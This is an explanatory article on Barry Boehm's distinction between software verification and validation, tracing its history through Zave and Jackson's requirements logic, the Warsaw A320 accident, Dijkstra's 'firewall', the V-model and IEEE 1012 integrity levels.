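# Barry Boehm's distinction between verification and validation in software and systems engineering

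## What Boehm proposed, and why

Engineers verify and validate software while they build it and before they hand it over. They verify it by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it serves the people who will use it. In 1979 the American software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as roughly two questions, "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?", and textbooks have repeated them ever since.

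Suppose a public library wants its books back on time, so it orders a program that emails each borrower three days before a loan ends. The programmers test the program, and every email goes to the right address on the right day. A year later, just as many books come back late, because most of the people who forget their books never open the library's email. The program passes verification but fails validation. More testing against the library's order would not have revealed the problem.

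A need is the change in the world that users and other affected people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. In this case, they want fewer late books. A requirement is a written statement of what the system must achieve or do, such as "remind borrowers before a loan expires". A specification is a written description of how the software must behave at its boundary with the world, including which loan records it reads, what time it runs, and what it sends to whom. In verification, engineers compare a product, or an intermediate document such as a design, with the specification it must meet. In validation, they compare a product or a specification with the need. Software engineers of Boehm's day often used "requirements specification" to mean both documents, which makes some of their writing unclear.

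They also divided a project into phases, in which the team settles the requirements, designs the program, writes the code, tests it, and then operates and maintains it. Each phase yields a product, at first documents and later code. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, advised teams to understand each product thoroughly, and preferably write it down, before moving on. The phases matter for both checks because everybody judges later work against the early documents, including any mistakes in them.

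### An old practice in new words

Boehm (1935–2022) studied mathematics at Harvard and learned to program during summers at Convair, a maker of aircraft and rockets. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Barry Boehm* (2017), he recalled his supervisor warning him that the computer cost $600 an hour and he cost $2, so he worked through his programs by hand before he ran them. He later worked at RAND, a research institute in Santa Monica, and then at TRW, an aerospace and defence contractor that built spacecraft and large command-and-control systems for the US military. The seven principles he published in 1983 summarized lessons from roughly 30 million hours of TRW's software work.

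Boehm pointed out that engineers on military projects had been checking programs against specifications long before he wrote about it. In *Software Engineering – As It Is*, Boehm (1979) quoted ten lessons from a 1961 paper by W. A. Hosier, who had worked on two American defence systems of the late 1950s, SAGE for air defence and BMEWS for early warning of ballistic missiles. Hosier told contractors to think about how they would verify a program while they were still writing its specification. Boehm compared the ten lessons with fifty term papers in which his students at the University of Southern California described recent local projects, and found that the projects ignored the lessons about half the time.

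In computer simulation, George Fishman and Philip Kiviat, at RAND in 1967, used "verification" for checking that a model behaves as its builder intends and "validation" for checking that it resembles the real system closely enough. Boehm worked at RAND in the same years, but that alone does not establish that he took the terms from them. In the US Navy, Goss's *Issues and Perspectives in the Validation of Tactical Software* (1978) already treated validation as a subject in its own right.

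Others had played on the word "right" before Boehm. In the 1960s, the management writer Peter Drucker contrasted doing the right things with doing things right. *Progress Toward System Integrity* (1979), published in the business computing newsletter EDP Analyzer, defined integrity in a computer system as doing "the right things" and doing "those things right". Boehm attached the contrast to "verification" and "validation", which software engineers already used loosely, and applied both checks to documents, before there was any program to run.

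### Three versions of the definition

In *Guidelines for Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, a paper for the Euro IFIP computing conference, Boehm (1979) defined verification as establishing the truth of the correspondence between a software product and its specification. He defined validation as establishing the fitness or worth of the product for its operational mission. He traced the words to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and *valere*, to be worth. He then restated the definitions informally as the two questions, and included a V-shaped drawing of the project's phases. A committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s gave the same Latin roots in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*.

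Boehm defined verification by a standard of truth and validation by a standard of worth. An engineer can check whether a program matches its specification by comparing the two. To judge the program's worth for a mission, the engineer has to know something about the mission, which the specification may describe incorrectly.

Boehm kept this version in his textbook *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). His diagram of the phases also shows when each check happens. The early phases, in which the team decides whether to build a system and what it must do, end with validation. The design phases end with verification, and the team validates the system again once it is in use.

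Boehm reworked the conference paper for the first issue of the magazine *IEEE Software* as *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). This time he used formal definitions, which match those in a glossary that the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, had issued the year before. UC Irvine's course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduce the definitions. Verification determines whether the products of one phase "fulfill the requirements established during the previous phase". Validation evaluates the software at the end of development "to ensure compliance with software requirements". The slides list the two familiar questions below these definitions, as if to restate them in plainer words.

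Written requirements are not a good substitute for the user's needs. By the formal definition of 1984, the library's program is valid because the library asked in writing for reminders and the finished program sends them. Nobody has to check whether books still come back late. Validation has become a second, larger verification that compares the program with the written requirements instead of the previous phase's document. It has also moved to the end of development, too late to keep a team from designing and coding the wrong thing, although Boehm wrote the article to help teams find problems early.

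Later teachers have mostly followed Boehm's questions rather than his formal wording. Pezze and Young, in a textbook on software testing, define validation as assessing how far a system meets "the user's real needs", and warn that this differs from conforming to a requirements specification.

Usage was unsettled in the early 1980s, even in Boehm's own writing. His second principle of 1983, "perform continuous validation", covered prototypes for users to try, but also a program that compared variable names and units across design documents, which is verification by his 1979 definition. Conversely, Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982), in *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, listed judging the adequacy of the requirements among the "verification activities".

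### Why a correct program is not enough

The paper with Hosier's lessons also contains the case for keeping the broad sense of validation. In it, Boehm built a definition of software engineering from two dictionary entries, taking the phrase "useful to man" from the entry for "engineering". He concluded from that phrase that engineers who only turn "an arbitrary set of specifications" into a correct program have not met their full responsibility. In his view, they must also help develop an appropriate specification and make sure that the resulting software is useful to somebody.

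Not everyone agreed. *Software Requirements*, a 1976 paper by two of Boehm's colleagues at TRW, T. E. Bell and T. A. Thayer, describes a school of thought that held requirements to be "correct by definition", so programmers should not question them. On that view, validation has no purpose, because there is nothing beyond the requirements document to check it against. Bell and Thayer thought the school was losing followers as companies saw the systems it produced. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had a more principled reason for keeping the programmer's responsibility narrow.

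Boehm supported his argument with examples. One team did what he called "a beautiful job" of structured programming on an order-processing system. In this method, the most admired of the day, programmers start with the top-level function and break it down step by step. The team had spent too little effort deciding what that function should be, and the system was less efficient, more prone to error and more frustrating to use than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced. Another team wrote a well-structured real-time system, one that has to respond within fixed times, but it could not keep up with the users' workload.

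These are anecdotes, and Boehm named neither project. He had some broader evidence that programming skill was seldom the main trouble. In 151 audits of US government computer systems between 1965 and 1976, auditors found poor planning in 51 per cent, poor control in 34 per cent and technology problems in 15 per cent. These figures support his plea for a wider view of the job, but they are weaker evidence about validation in particular, because a badly planned project can still have the right aim.

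### Checking a specification before any code exists

To catch the order-processing mistake in time, a team has only the written specification to examine. Boehm's papers of 1979 and 1984 gave four criteria for judging a specification: completeness, consistency, feasibility and testability.

A specification is complete when all its parts are present and fully worked out. Some gaps are easy to see, such as an entry that reads "to be determined" or a reference to a table that does not exist. The dangerous gaps are not visible in the text. For example, the library's specification could have no provision for borrowers without an email address and still look complete. Adrion and colleagues called omissions "particularly pernicious and difficult to discover", and advised teams to write out scenarios of how people would use the system, partly to find them.

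Consistency means that the provisions do not conflict with one another or with the documents above them. In the library's case, one page might count the three days as calendar days and another as days the library is open. Many design errors at TRW were simple inconsistencies like this, in which two documents gave different names, units, coordinate systems or allowable ranges for the same item. The company wrote a program, the design assertion consistency checker, to look for them. Boehm reported that on a project with 186 modules and 967 inputs and outputs, it found more than 50 significant mismatches for less than $30 of computer time.

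Boehm considered a specification feasible if the system's benefits over its whole life would exceed its costs. The team must therefore ask whether people will be able to use the system and whether programmers will be able to maintain it, as well as whether it can be built. A specification that has the library send 20,000 messages a day from an account limited to 500 is infeasible because no one could build a system that meets it. The real-time system that could not keep up failed for the same reason, and Boehm thought an early study of the workload would have shown this. Of the four criteria, feasibility is the most closely tied to the need, because a team cannot estimate benefits without asking who will benefit.

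A specification is testable when someone can name an affordable way of telling whether the finished software satisfies it. "Reminders shall arrive in good time" fails. So did a sentence that Hosier had offered as a warning in 1961: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." One of the student reports from 1979 described a review that took weeks and still left phrases like "appropriate response" in the document. Boehm showed how to repair such sentences:

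| Not testable | Testable |
|---|---|
| Accuracy sufficient to support mission planning | Position within 50 feet along the orbit and 20 feet off it |
| Real-time response to status queries | Answers within 2 seconds, 10 seconds or 2 minutes, according to the type of query |
| Adequate memory for growth | An added 25 per cent of contiguous memory |

To rewrite a vague requirement so that it can be tested, a team has to make a decision that the vague wording let it put off. Boehm thought this was why teams so often postponed the rewriting. The decision may still be a bad one. A response time of "within 2 seconds" is testable, but it may be faster than any user needs or too slow for the person at the console. Somebody has to look beyond the document to find out.

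Boehm's techniques therefore range from simple reading to trials that take much more work. In the library's case, someone other than the author might first read the specification with a checklist of things authors tend to forget. A second person traces every cross-reference, and the team interviews the librarians. Someone does a rough calculation and discovers the limit of 500 messages. The team then follows an imaginary borrower through a month of loans, holidays and renewals, and discovers the problem of the person without email. Last, they build a rough prototype, send reminders to thirty real borrowers, and learn that hardly any of them opened the message. The original mistake emerges only at that step, or perhaps in a good interview. For larger systems, Boehm added automated cross-referencing, computer simulation and, where the stakes justify the work, mathematical proof.

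Boehm objected to reviews in which reviewers get a huge stack of paper at nine in the morning and must settle every problem in it by half past five. He wanted them to have the document a week to a month ahead, with briefings in the meantime. He suggested one to four reviewers for each piece of a design, excluding managers but generally including the people who would later program and test it. He also wanted the user's manual drafted before the program existed, so that users could read in their own terms what the system would do for them from day to day and what they would have to do. Simulations also helped to check a design, because the specialists who tried to build a valid model of it generally found inconsistencies as they worked.

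### The price of finding out late

All this takes time when everybody wants to see code. Boehm justified it on economic grounds. On large projects at TRW and IBM, errors in requirements and design outnumbered coding errors, so most of the mistakes were there before anyone wrote code. The longer an error survived, the more it cost. If a mistaken requirement isn't found until a user runs into it, the team has to rework the design, code, manuals and training material based on it, and then test everything again.

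Boehm estimated how much the cost of fixing an error rises with delay, using data from TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, a requirements error could cost about 100 times as much to fix once the system was in operation as in the requirements phase. On small projects, the ratio was between 4 and 6 to 1, based on his separate 1980 study. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili repeated the figure of 100 for large systems and gave about 5 to 1 for small, non-critical ones, adding that a good architecture could limit the increase even in large systems.

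The factor of 100 became one of the most quoted numbers in software engineering, usually without Boehm's lower figure for small projects. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Tim Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in records from 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. They found that resolving a problem in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort.

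That is strong evidence against the number as a general law. Its bearing on Boehm's advice is less clear, because the teams in the study were already doing much of what he recommended. They followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method in which engineers log the time they spend on each defect and review their work early. Probably few of their projects resembled a military command system of the 1970s. Boehm's own data was also weak in one respect. An error that slips past every review and test may be harder to fix to begin with, and a chart of average cost by phase cannot separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of finding the error late. The safest conclusion is that late repair was sometimes extremely expensive on big systems of his time, and that nobody should assume a factor of 100 on a modern project without measuring it.

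He also cited more direct evidence for early checks, which doesn't depend on a theory about how costs grow. In a fairly well-controlled IBM study, Michael Fagan found that inspections of design and code saved 23 per cent of programmers' time during coding and cut errors in operation by 38 per cent. This evidence mostly concerns verification, though, because inspectors compare a design or a piece of code with the higher-level document it is based on.

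Boehm had an argument for validation that does not depend on repair costs. He thought that trying to settle and freeze all the requirements before programming would generally fail because requirements change. At IBM's Santa Teresa laboratory, they changed by 25 per cent during the average project. Delivering a first attempt and tuning it to what users report is also difficult, because people devise ways of working around the faults of even an unsuitable system, and those habits are extremely hard to change. By then some of the better ways of working are practically out of reach. Sometimes a system is abandoned before any tuning starts. Boehm mentioned medical information systems that hospitals scrapped outright because they were so far from what the doctors would accept.

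## How the two checks differ in logic, and where they overlap

A hospital system can fully match its specification even if doctors refuse to use it. Boehm's two questions show that such a system passes verification and fails validation, but they do not explain how software can meet its specification without meeting the need. In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who both worked with AT&T Bell Laboratories, supplied an explanation. A specification for a system that acts on the world relies on facts about that world that the specification does not include.

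Zave recalls that she and Jackson felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic matters such as control. Their work began with a 1992 conference paper and matured in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, takes its definitions from that paper and sorts statements by grammatical mood. Requirements and specifications express wishes, while domain assumptions state facts that are meant to hold whatever the software does.

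### From the program to the need

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The customer's requirement, R, is that the car comes to a floor when somebody presses the button there. R concerns the car and the passengers, not the computer. The computer cannot detect the car directly. It can only set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. The specification, S, is limited to these shared events: set the motor upwards, switch it on, wait until the sensor comes on, and switch it off.

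Nothing in S brings a car to a floor. For that, the engineer needs domain assumptions, K, about the equipment. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. It therefore halts a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough for people to step out. The engineer can now deduce the requirement:

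K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left by logic alone. Jackson preferred it to a plain "if K and S, then R" because that sentence could itself be a fact about lifts that somebody would have to check, and he wanted all the facts to be in K.

The programmer has a similar deduction to make. The computer, C, running the program, P, must behave as specified:

C, P ⊢ S

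Engineers verify the program by establishing this second line. To validate, they ask whether K is true and whether R expresses the need. Suppose the lift's brake is worn and the car rises 10 inches after the motor stops. The car halts almost two inches too high and people trip, although both deductions are logically valid and the program has no bugs.

In the library's case, K included the false belief that borrowers read the library's emails. R could also have been wrong. If borrowers know their books are due and keep them anyway, a reminder will not bring the books back even if everyone reads it.

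Teachers disagree about what to call the first deduction, from K and S to R. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, counts it as verification. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call it the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". Verification fits the logic better, because the engineer is comparing one document with another. But somebody who knows about lifts must first write K down, and in practice much of the validation happens during that step.

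### What a proof can settle

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. If K is false, the proof that S achieves R is still valid, but it doesn't establish what the lift will do. An engineer can try to prove K too, for example by deducing the stopping distance from the brake's friction and the car's weight, but the values for friction and weight are then assumptions that someone has to check by measurement.

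In Jackson's view, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, so nobody can list them all in advance and prove that none will occur. Programmers avoid this difficulty because other engineers have already dealt with it for them. Jackson pointed out that people can argue about whether one car hit another, but not about whether somebody pressed a key on a keyboard, because the circuitry was built to detect a key press unambiguously.

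R raises a different problem, which Jackson and Zave (1995) illustrated in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying. The computer cannot detect an entry, but it can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier. Visitors have to push before they enter, and the next visitor cannot push until the previous one has entered. An engineer can therefore prove that entries never outnumber pushes, and that the computer only has to lock the barrier before pushes outnumber coins.

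Jackson and Zave then asked whether the requirement was about a turnstile or about the zoo's profits, and whether the developers might recommend free entry, or selling the zoo and redeveloping the land. The developers cannot determine by logic alone how broadly to define the requirement, so Jackson and Zave left that decision to the customer. Once the customer has decided, the engineers can write R down and reason from it.

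Easterbrook calls validation inherently subjective, because two people may disagree about the facts or about what they want. That is too strong for K, the assumptions about the world. An engineer can find out whether a wheel turns on a wet runway, but cannot list every circumstance to test. Easterbrook gives an example of one that could be missed, in which a mouse stows away in an aircraft's wheel compartment and exercises on the wheel. With R, the requirements, people may still disagree after they have agreed on every fact.

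### Wheels turning at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and went over an earth bank. Two people died, as Ladkin records in a study of the aircraft's braking system. Jackson made the accident the standard example of a false domain assumption.

Pilots use reverse thrust, which directs the engines' thrust forwards, to slow an aircraft after it lands. In the air it can be catastrophic, so the software has to keep it off until the aircraft is down. The software cannot sense "on the runway" directly. In Jackson's simplified version, it relies on sensors that send pulses when the wheels turn. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, set out the statements in nearly this form:

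| | Statement | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | False |
| S | Reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the sensors send pulses | True |
| K1 | The sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning | True |
| K2 | The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | False |

The deduction is valid because S, K1 and K2 together imply R. But the aircraft touched down lightly on a wet runway, and in Jackson's version it moved along the runway without its wheels turning. K2 was false, so the software kept reverse thrust off when the pilots needed it. A tester could have run every combination of pulses through the program without finding a fault.

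Easterbrook's slightly different wording of the requirement permits reverse thrust "only when" the aircraft is moving on the runway. Read strictly, this forbids reverse thrust in the air but doesn't require it on the ground, so the software at Warsaw complied. A system that never enabled reverse thrust would also comply. Whoever wrote such a requirement was thinking about the danger of an aircraft braking in flight and forgot the danger of one failing to brake on the runway.

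On the real aircraft, according to the Polish accident report, the reversers depended on weight compressing the shock absorbers of both main landing gear legs, not on turning wheels. The spoilers, wing panels that help to slow the aircraft, came up if both legs were compressed or if the wheels on both sides were turning at the equivalent of 72 knots. The aircraft landed on its right leg, and the left one came down about nine seconds later. The false assumption was therefore that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on both legs. This was not the only cause of the accident, because the crew had come in fast to allow for gusts and the wind had swung round behind them.

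O'Reilly's textbook account, *Reliability requirements*, reports that the inquiry found no errors in the control system, which had operated as specified. Domain assumptions can also be about people, such as Boeing's assumption about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond to a misfiring control system.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 through the opposite kind of mistake. The specification for a file produced by the ground software called for the thrusters' impulse in newton-seconds, but the program wrote it in pound-force seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the thrusters' effect on the spacecraft's path by that factor, as NASA's mishap investigation board reported that November. The spacecraft came in too close to Mars. The specification was right, but the program did not meet it. An engineer could have found the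 fault by comparing the file with the specification, without knowing what scientists wanted from the mission.

### Dijkstra's firewall

Dijkstra knew that a correct program can be useless, but he wanted people to treat usefulness as a separate problem. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson quotes the 1989 passage in which Dijkstra named the two problems and described the specification as a "firewall" between them. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a machine that meets the specification is "the engine we would like to have". The "correctness problem" is how to design a machine that meets it.

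Dijkstra had a good case for the firewall. People find out what is pleasant through psychology and experiment, and their findings are always provisional. A programmer can settle correctness by manipulating symbols, and the result covers every input, including those no tester would think of. A programmer who keeps adjusting the program to new guesses about its users loses that certainty, because there is no fixed statement to prove the program against, and still doesn't become a good psychologist. So if computing science has its own method, computing scientists should work on the problem it can solve. In Jackson and Zave's notation, that problem is proving C, P ⊢ S. Dijkstra thought the other problem called for other skills, not that it was unimportant.

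Jackson replied that the firewall fails even for small mathematical programs. Nobody can write a program that prints the first thousand primes without knowing what a prime is, and that knowledge comes from outside the program. This objection is weak, because a definition of primes is as formal as the program and could go into the specification. His argument about physical systems is stronger. In these systems, one part of the software changes something in the world and another part responds to the change, so the parts interact outside the computer. He concluded that it is "simply impossible" for a specification to cleanly separate the software's behaviour from the world's.

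That goes further than Jackson went in 1997, when he wrote that a specification lets programmers reason about their software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement. That earlier view is very close to Dijkstra's. It seems right for a lift or a turnstile, where a few switches and sensors connect the computer to everything else. Jackson's later view is more convincing for a radiotherapy machine, where staff, patients and equipment all react to one another.

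Boehm's case for prototypes raises a different difficulty, which is that people often cannot say what engine they would like until they have used something similar. Easterbrook observes that a user who sees an early prototype usually thinks of new things she would like it to do, and that people discovered nearly all the most practical uses of the web only after it existed. Dijkstra allowed for experiments, so a prototype doesn't break his rules. But somebody has to program it before there is a firm specification, and the specification changes once users have tried the prototype. The firewall can protect the proof of any one version, but programmers may still have to start again on the next.

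### One test, two comparisons

In practice, verification and validation are harder to separate because one test can serve both purposes. Suppose the library runs its finished program for a month with real borrowers. The librarians can verify the program by checking its log to see whether each email went out on the right day, and validate it by checking the shelves to see whether the books came back. The committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software reported in 1993 that practitioners do not separate verification from validation, and tests like this one help explain why.

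Engineers apply both checks to documents as well as products. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, showed a grid by two colleagues, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek. Verifying requirements means asking whether they meet basic standards of quality such as completeness, while validating them means asking whether they represent what the customer needs. Engineers also verify and validate the product itself, so "we have validated it" can refer to either the requirements or the product. Michael Ryan and Lou Wheatcraft (2017) therefore want engineers to name the object each time, as in "requirements validation" or "system validation".

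Armstrong was more worried that validation was turning into a second round of verification. He found a textbook that describes validation as making sure the system meets all the customer's initial requirements, and a 2006 manual from the US aviation regulator that limits it to checking that the requirements are correct and complete. In one case, engineers discussed whether a maximum delivery time for messages conflicted with a rule that allowed some data to go missing, since a lost message never arrives. Nobody considered whether the time they had specified made any difference to operations.

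When Armstrong asked his students how to reduce the risk of failing validation, most proposed extra tests against the specification or wider design margins. Few suggested visiting the site or showing users a prototype. During company appraisals, he heard people say, "We don't do validation, the customer does". These are a teacher's impressions, and he gives no counts. His own opening slide defines validation as compliance with "an original requirement", which somewhat supports his point that the meaning shifts easily.

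### A formal theory of the overlap

Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, tried to settle the relation between the two checks by proof. They describe a sequence that starts with the real need and ends with the system. People first write the real need down as a set of desired outcomes, which the paper calls "needs" and which correspond to R. Engineers then work out how a system would produce those outcomes together with the people and equipment around it. From this they derive what the system itself must do, which the paper calls "requirements" and which corresponds to S.

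At each layer, engineers can verify a written statement by checking that it follows the rules of its language, and validate it by checking it against the layer above. Large systems have more layers because engineers divide the system's specification among its parts. A part is valid if it helps the whole system meet its specification. Showing that an aircraft meets its specification with a new engine installed therefore both verifies the aircraft and validates the engine.

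The theory has three axioms: people can collect information about a system, they can collect information about how it operates with other systems, and their information shapes their confidence. These are hard to disagree with, but the proofs rest almost entirely on the definitions, which are open to dispute.

Kannan and Salado define validity through belief. Writing B(S) for the belief that the system meets S, they call the specification valid when two conditions hold for the chosen design:

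B(S) ⊨ B(R) and ¬B(S) ⊨ ¬B(R)

The first, sufficiency, means that anyone who believes the system meets S must also believe that it achieves R. The second, necessity, means that anyone who lacks the belief about S must also lack the belief about R. Neither condition requires the beliefs to be true. In Jackson's account of the Warsaw accident, the engineers believed that wheels turn exactly when an aircraft is on the runway, so for them the specification was valid. Jackson and Zave's scheme is better here because it records such assumptions separately, in K, where someone can question them.

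Kannan and Salado call a system "proxy-valid" when the evidence gives enough confidence that it meets the written needs, and "valid" when the finished system's outcomes actually satisfy every goal of the people concerned. The library's program could pass every check against a written request for reminders, and so be proxy-valid, without getting the books returned.

Some of Kannan and Salado's theorems are less secure. They state that a proxy-valid system cannot be valid if the written needs are invalid. But their definition also makes needs invalid when they go beyond what the goals require, and a system that meets excessive needs may well satisfy every goal. They also state that a contradictory specification is never valid, and that every specification is valid if the written needs contradict one another. These two results conflict when the specification and the needs both contain contradictions.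 The proof of the second result is mistaken. Because anything follows from a contradiction, any specification follows from contradictory needs, but sufficiency requires the needs to follow from the specification.

The theorems on overlap do not depend on these mistakes. They concern what a successful check of one kind tells an engineer about the other:

| Relation of S to R | Does successful verification support belief in R? | Does successful validation support belief in S? |
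|---|---|---|
| Sufficient and necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient only | Yes | No |
| Necessary only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Suppose that email reminders would be enough to bring the library's books back, but that phone calls from a volunteer would work too. Meeting the specification is then sufficient but not necessary for getting the books back. If the emails go out properly, the librarians can expect the books, but the return of the books doesn't show that the emails went out, because the phone calls may have been the cause.

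Kannan and Salado conclude that verification activities are a subset of validation activities, provided that the engineers derived the specification correctly from the needs. Checking that derivation is most of the purpose of validation. In Jackson's simplified aircraft example, an engineer who trusted the derivation could have counted every bench test of the wheel sensors as validation. To test the derivation, someone would have had to land on a flooded runway, or at least ask a pilot what happens there.

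## Who checks what, and when: the V-model, IEEE 1012 and NASA

On a large project, somebody has to decide who will ask the pilot, and when. Engineers often plan this with the V-model, a diagram whose left arm runs down from the need, through increasingly detailed documents, to the code. The right arm runs back up through tests of larger and larger pieces of the system. Each test is level with the document that testers use to judge its result.

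Boehm used a V of this kind in his 1979 conference paper. According to O'Reilly's *The V-Model*, he assigned the upper part to validation and the lower part to verification. The 1979 paper's definitions place the border between them at the specification. Boehm's V therefore has validation at the top of both arms, before design begins and again once the system works.

Nobody knows who drew the first V. O'Reilly says it probably dates from the 1960s, though no public document from then survives to confirm it, and suggests that several groups arrived at the shape separately. Engineers at Hughes Aircraft drew one in about 1982 for a bid to modernise American air traffic control, and Paul Rook published one in Britain in 1986. The German company IABG developed its V-Modell for the defence ministry, and the interior ministry adopted it for civilian authorities in 1992. Kevin Forsberg and Harold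 Mooz developed theirs for satellite systems and presented it to American systems engineers in 1991. Boehm's V is earlier than these four, but the others didn't necessarily copy it.

### One requirement around the V

The library's reminder program is small enough to follow all the way round:

| Level | Left arm: what the team writes down | Right arm: what somebody checks later |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Fewer late books | Librarians count the late books after some months of use |
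| Requirement | Remind borrowers before a loan expires | Librarians try the program on real loans (acceptance test) |
| Specification | At 2 a.m. each day, email every borrower whose loan ends in three days | Testers run the program on a copy of the loan records and compare the emails with a list they made by hand (system test) |
| Design | One module picks the loans and another sends the emails | Programmers join the modules and check that every loan picked leads to an email (integration test) |
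| Module | The date routine counts calendar days, including holidays | A programmer tries the routine on pairs of dates, including 29 February (unit test) |

The code sits at the point of the V, below the last row. The team also verifies on the way down, for example by checking the design against the specification before anyone writes the code. To make sure no requirement is missed, engineers maintain traceability, which means they record links from each requirement to the design, code and tests based on it. If the library later changes three days to five, programmers can follow the links to everything they have to alter. The links don't show whether a requirement is right, since a mistaken requirement can be linked to a test that the program passes.

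The tests of the module, the design and the specification are clearly verification, and counting late books is validation. People use both terms for the acceptance test. Many engineers call it validation because the customer carries it out, but if the librarians only confirm that reminders arrive, they are checking the program against their own written order, which is verification.

Critics object that a team reading the diagram from left to right will leave validation until last. The team would then discover the library's false belief about email only at the end of the project, when, on Boehm's figures, it costs most to correct. Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, also criticised textbooks that confine validation to the start and end of a project. He called that view "misguided" because it assumes that customers can state all their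 needs at the start and will not change their minds.

Defenders of the V reply that a team can validate on the left arm too, as Boehm's own drawing implies. NASA's *SWE-055*, a rule in the agency's software handbook, requires project managers to validate requirements. Its guidance suggests ways to do this before any code exists, such as writing down how people will operate the system, sketching screens on paper, or going through draft test cases with the users. Drafting a test case is itself useful because the author has to think through the whole operation. The guidance also warns that teams forget to revalidate requirements after changing them.

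This answers the objection to the diagram, but not the worry about how people use it. Under the same rule, assurance staff must confirm that software testing has shown the product working in the customer's environment, and all four suggested measures count tests or tested requirements. A manager could get a perfect score on all four without showing anyone a sketch. NASA also lists the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter as a lesson in requirements validation, although the software violated a written specification.

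### How much checking is enough

The V-model sets out the order of work but not how much to do. For that, engineers can use IEEE 1012, a voluntary standard whose scope has grown since its first edition. According to IEEE (2025), the 1986 edition covered only the format and content of plans for verifying and validating software, and set minimum tasks for critical software. The 1998 edition described the work itself and included instructions to assess software together with its hardware, operators and users. In 2012 IEEE extended the standard to whole systems and hardware, although it added "hardware" to the title only in 2016. The current edition, approved in November 2024 and published in August 2025, covers systems, software, hardware and the interfaces between them. Jackson's lift and aircraft examples suggest why the wider scope was sensible, since the software can be faultless while the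 whole system fails.

The 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), gives the fullest definitions. Verification provides evidence that a product conforms to its requirements, that the team has followed the relevant standards, and that each activity is complete enough for the next to begin. Validation provides evidence that the software satisfies the system requirements allocated to it, solves "the right problem", and satisfies its intended use and the users' needs. The standard's examples of solving the right problem include modelling physical laws correctly and using the proper assumptions about the system.

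Most of this is close to Boehm's question about building the right product. The mention of assumptions improves on it, because it directs engineers to what Jackson called K, such as the belief that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on both legs. But satisfying the system requirements allocated to the software is verification by Boehm's 1979 definition, and it is by far the easiest part of validation to document. A team in a hurry can fill its validation report with test results and say little about users. The 2004 edition does avoid the V-model's timing problem, since it calls for engineers to do all this work in parallel with development rather than at the end.

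How much they do depends on the integrity level, a grade of criticality from 1 to 4. An annex suggests a way of choosing it, though a project may use another. Engineers grade the consequence of an error, and then the likelihood of the operating conditions in which the error would matter. "Reasonable" is the highest likelihood:

| Consequence | Infrequent | Occasional | Probable | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
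| Catastrophic (such as loss of life) | 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Critical (such as permanent injury) | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Marginal (such as severe but passing injury) | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Negligible (such as inconvenience) | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

If the routine that stops the motor in Jackson's lift misses a signal from the floor sensor, the car overshoots and somebody may fall and be permanently injured, so the consequence is critical. If dust makes the sensor flicker now and then, the likelihood is occasional and the routine gets level 3. An engineer who has worked in dustier buildings might call the likelihood "probable" and argue for level 4. The routine that lights up the floor number gets level 1 or 2 however often it fails, because its failure can cause nothing worse than annoyance.

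IEEE sets minimum tasks for each level and expects engineers to do them with more intensity and rigour as the level rises. Greater intensity means covering a wider range of normal and abnormal conditions, and greater rigour means using more formal techniques and keeping fuller records. For the floor display, a tester might press each button once and look at the display. For the motor routine, the checkers would also consider a stuck sensor, two sensors that come on together and a power cut between floors, and would record each result so that somebody else could repeat the work.

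The scheme grades software by the harm an error could do, not by how unsure the team is about what people want. The library's program would get level 1 and the lightest checking, because an unread email injures nobody, yet it badly needed validation. Grading by harm is a reasonable way to protect the public but a poor guide to how much time a team should spend with its users.

### How far away the checkers should be

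The 2004 edition did not assign the work to any particular organisation. Developers know the software best, but they are likely to repeat in their tests any misunderstanding they had when they wrote the code. On critical projects, customers therefore often pay for independent verification and validation (IV&V) by people outside the development organisation.

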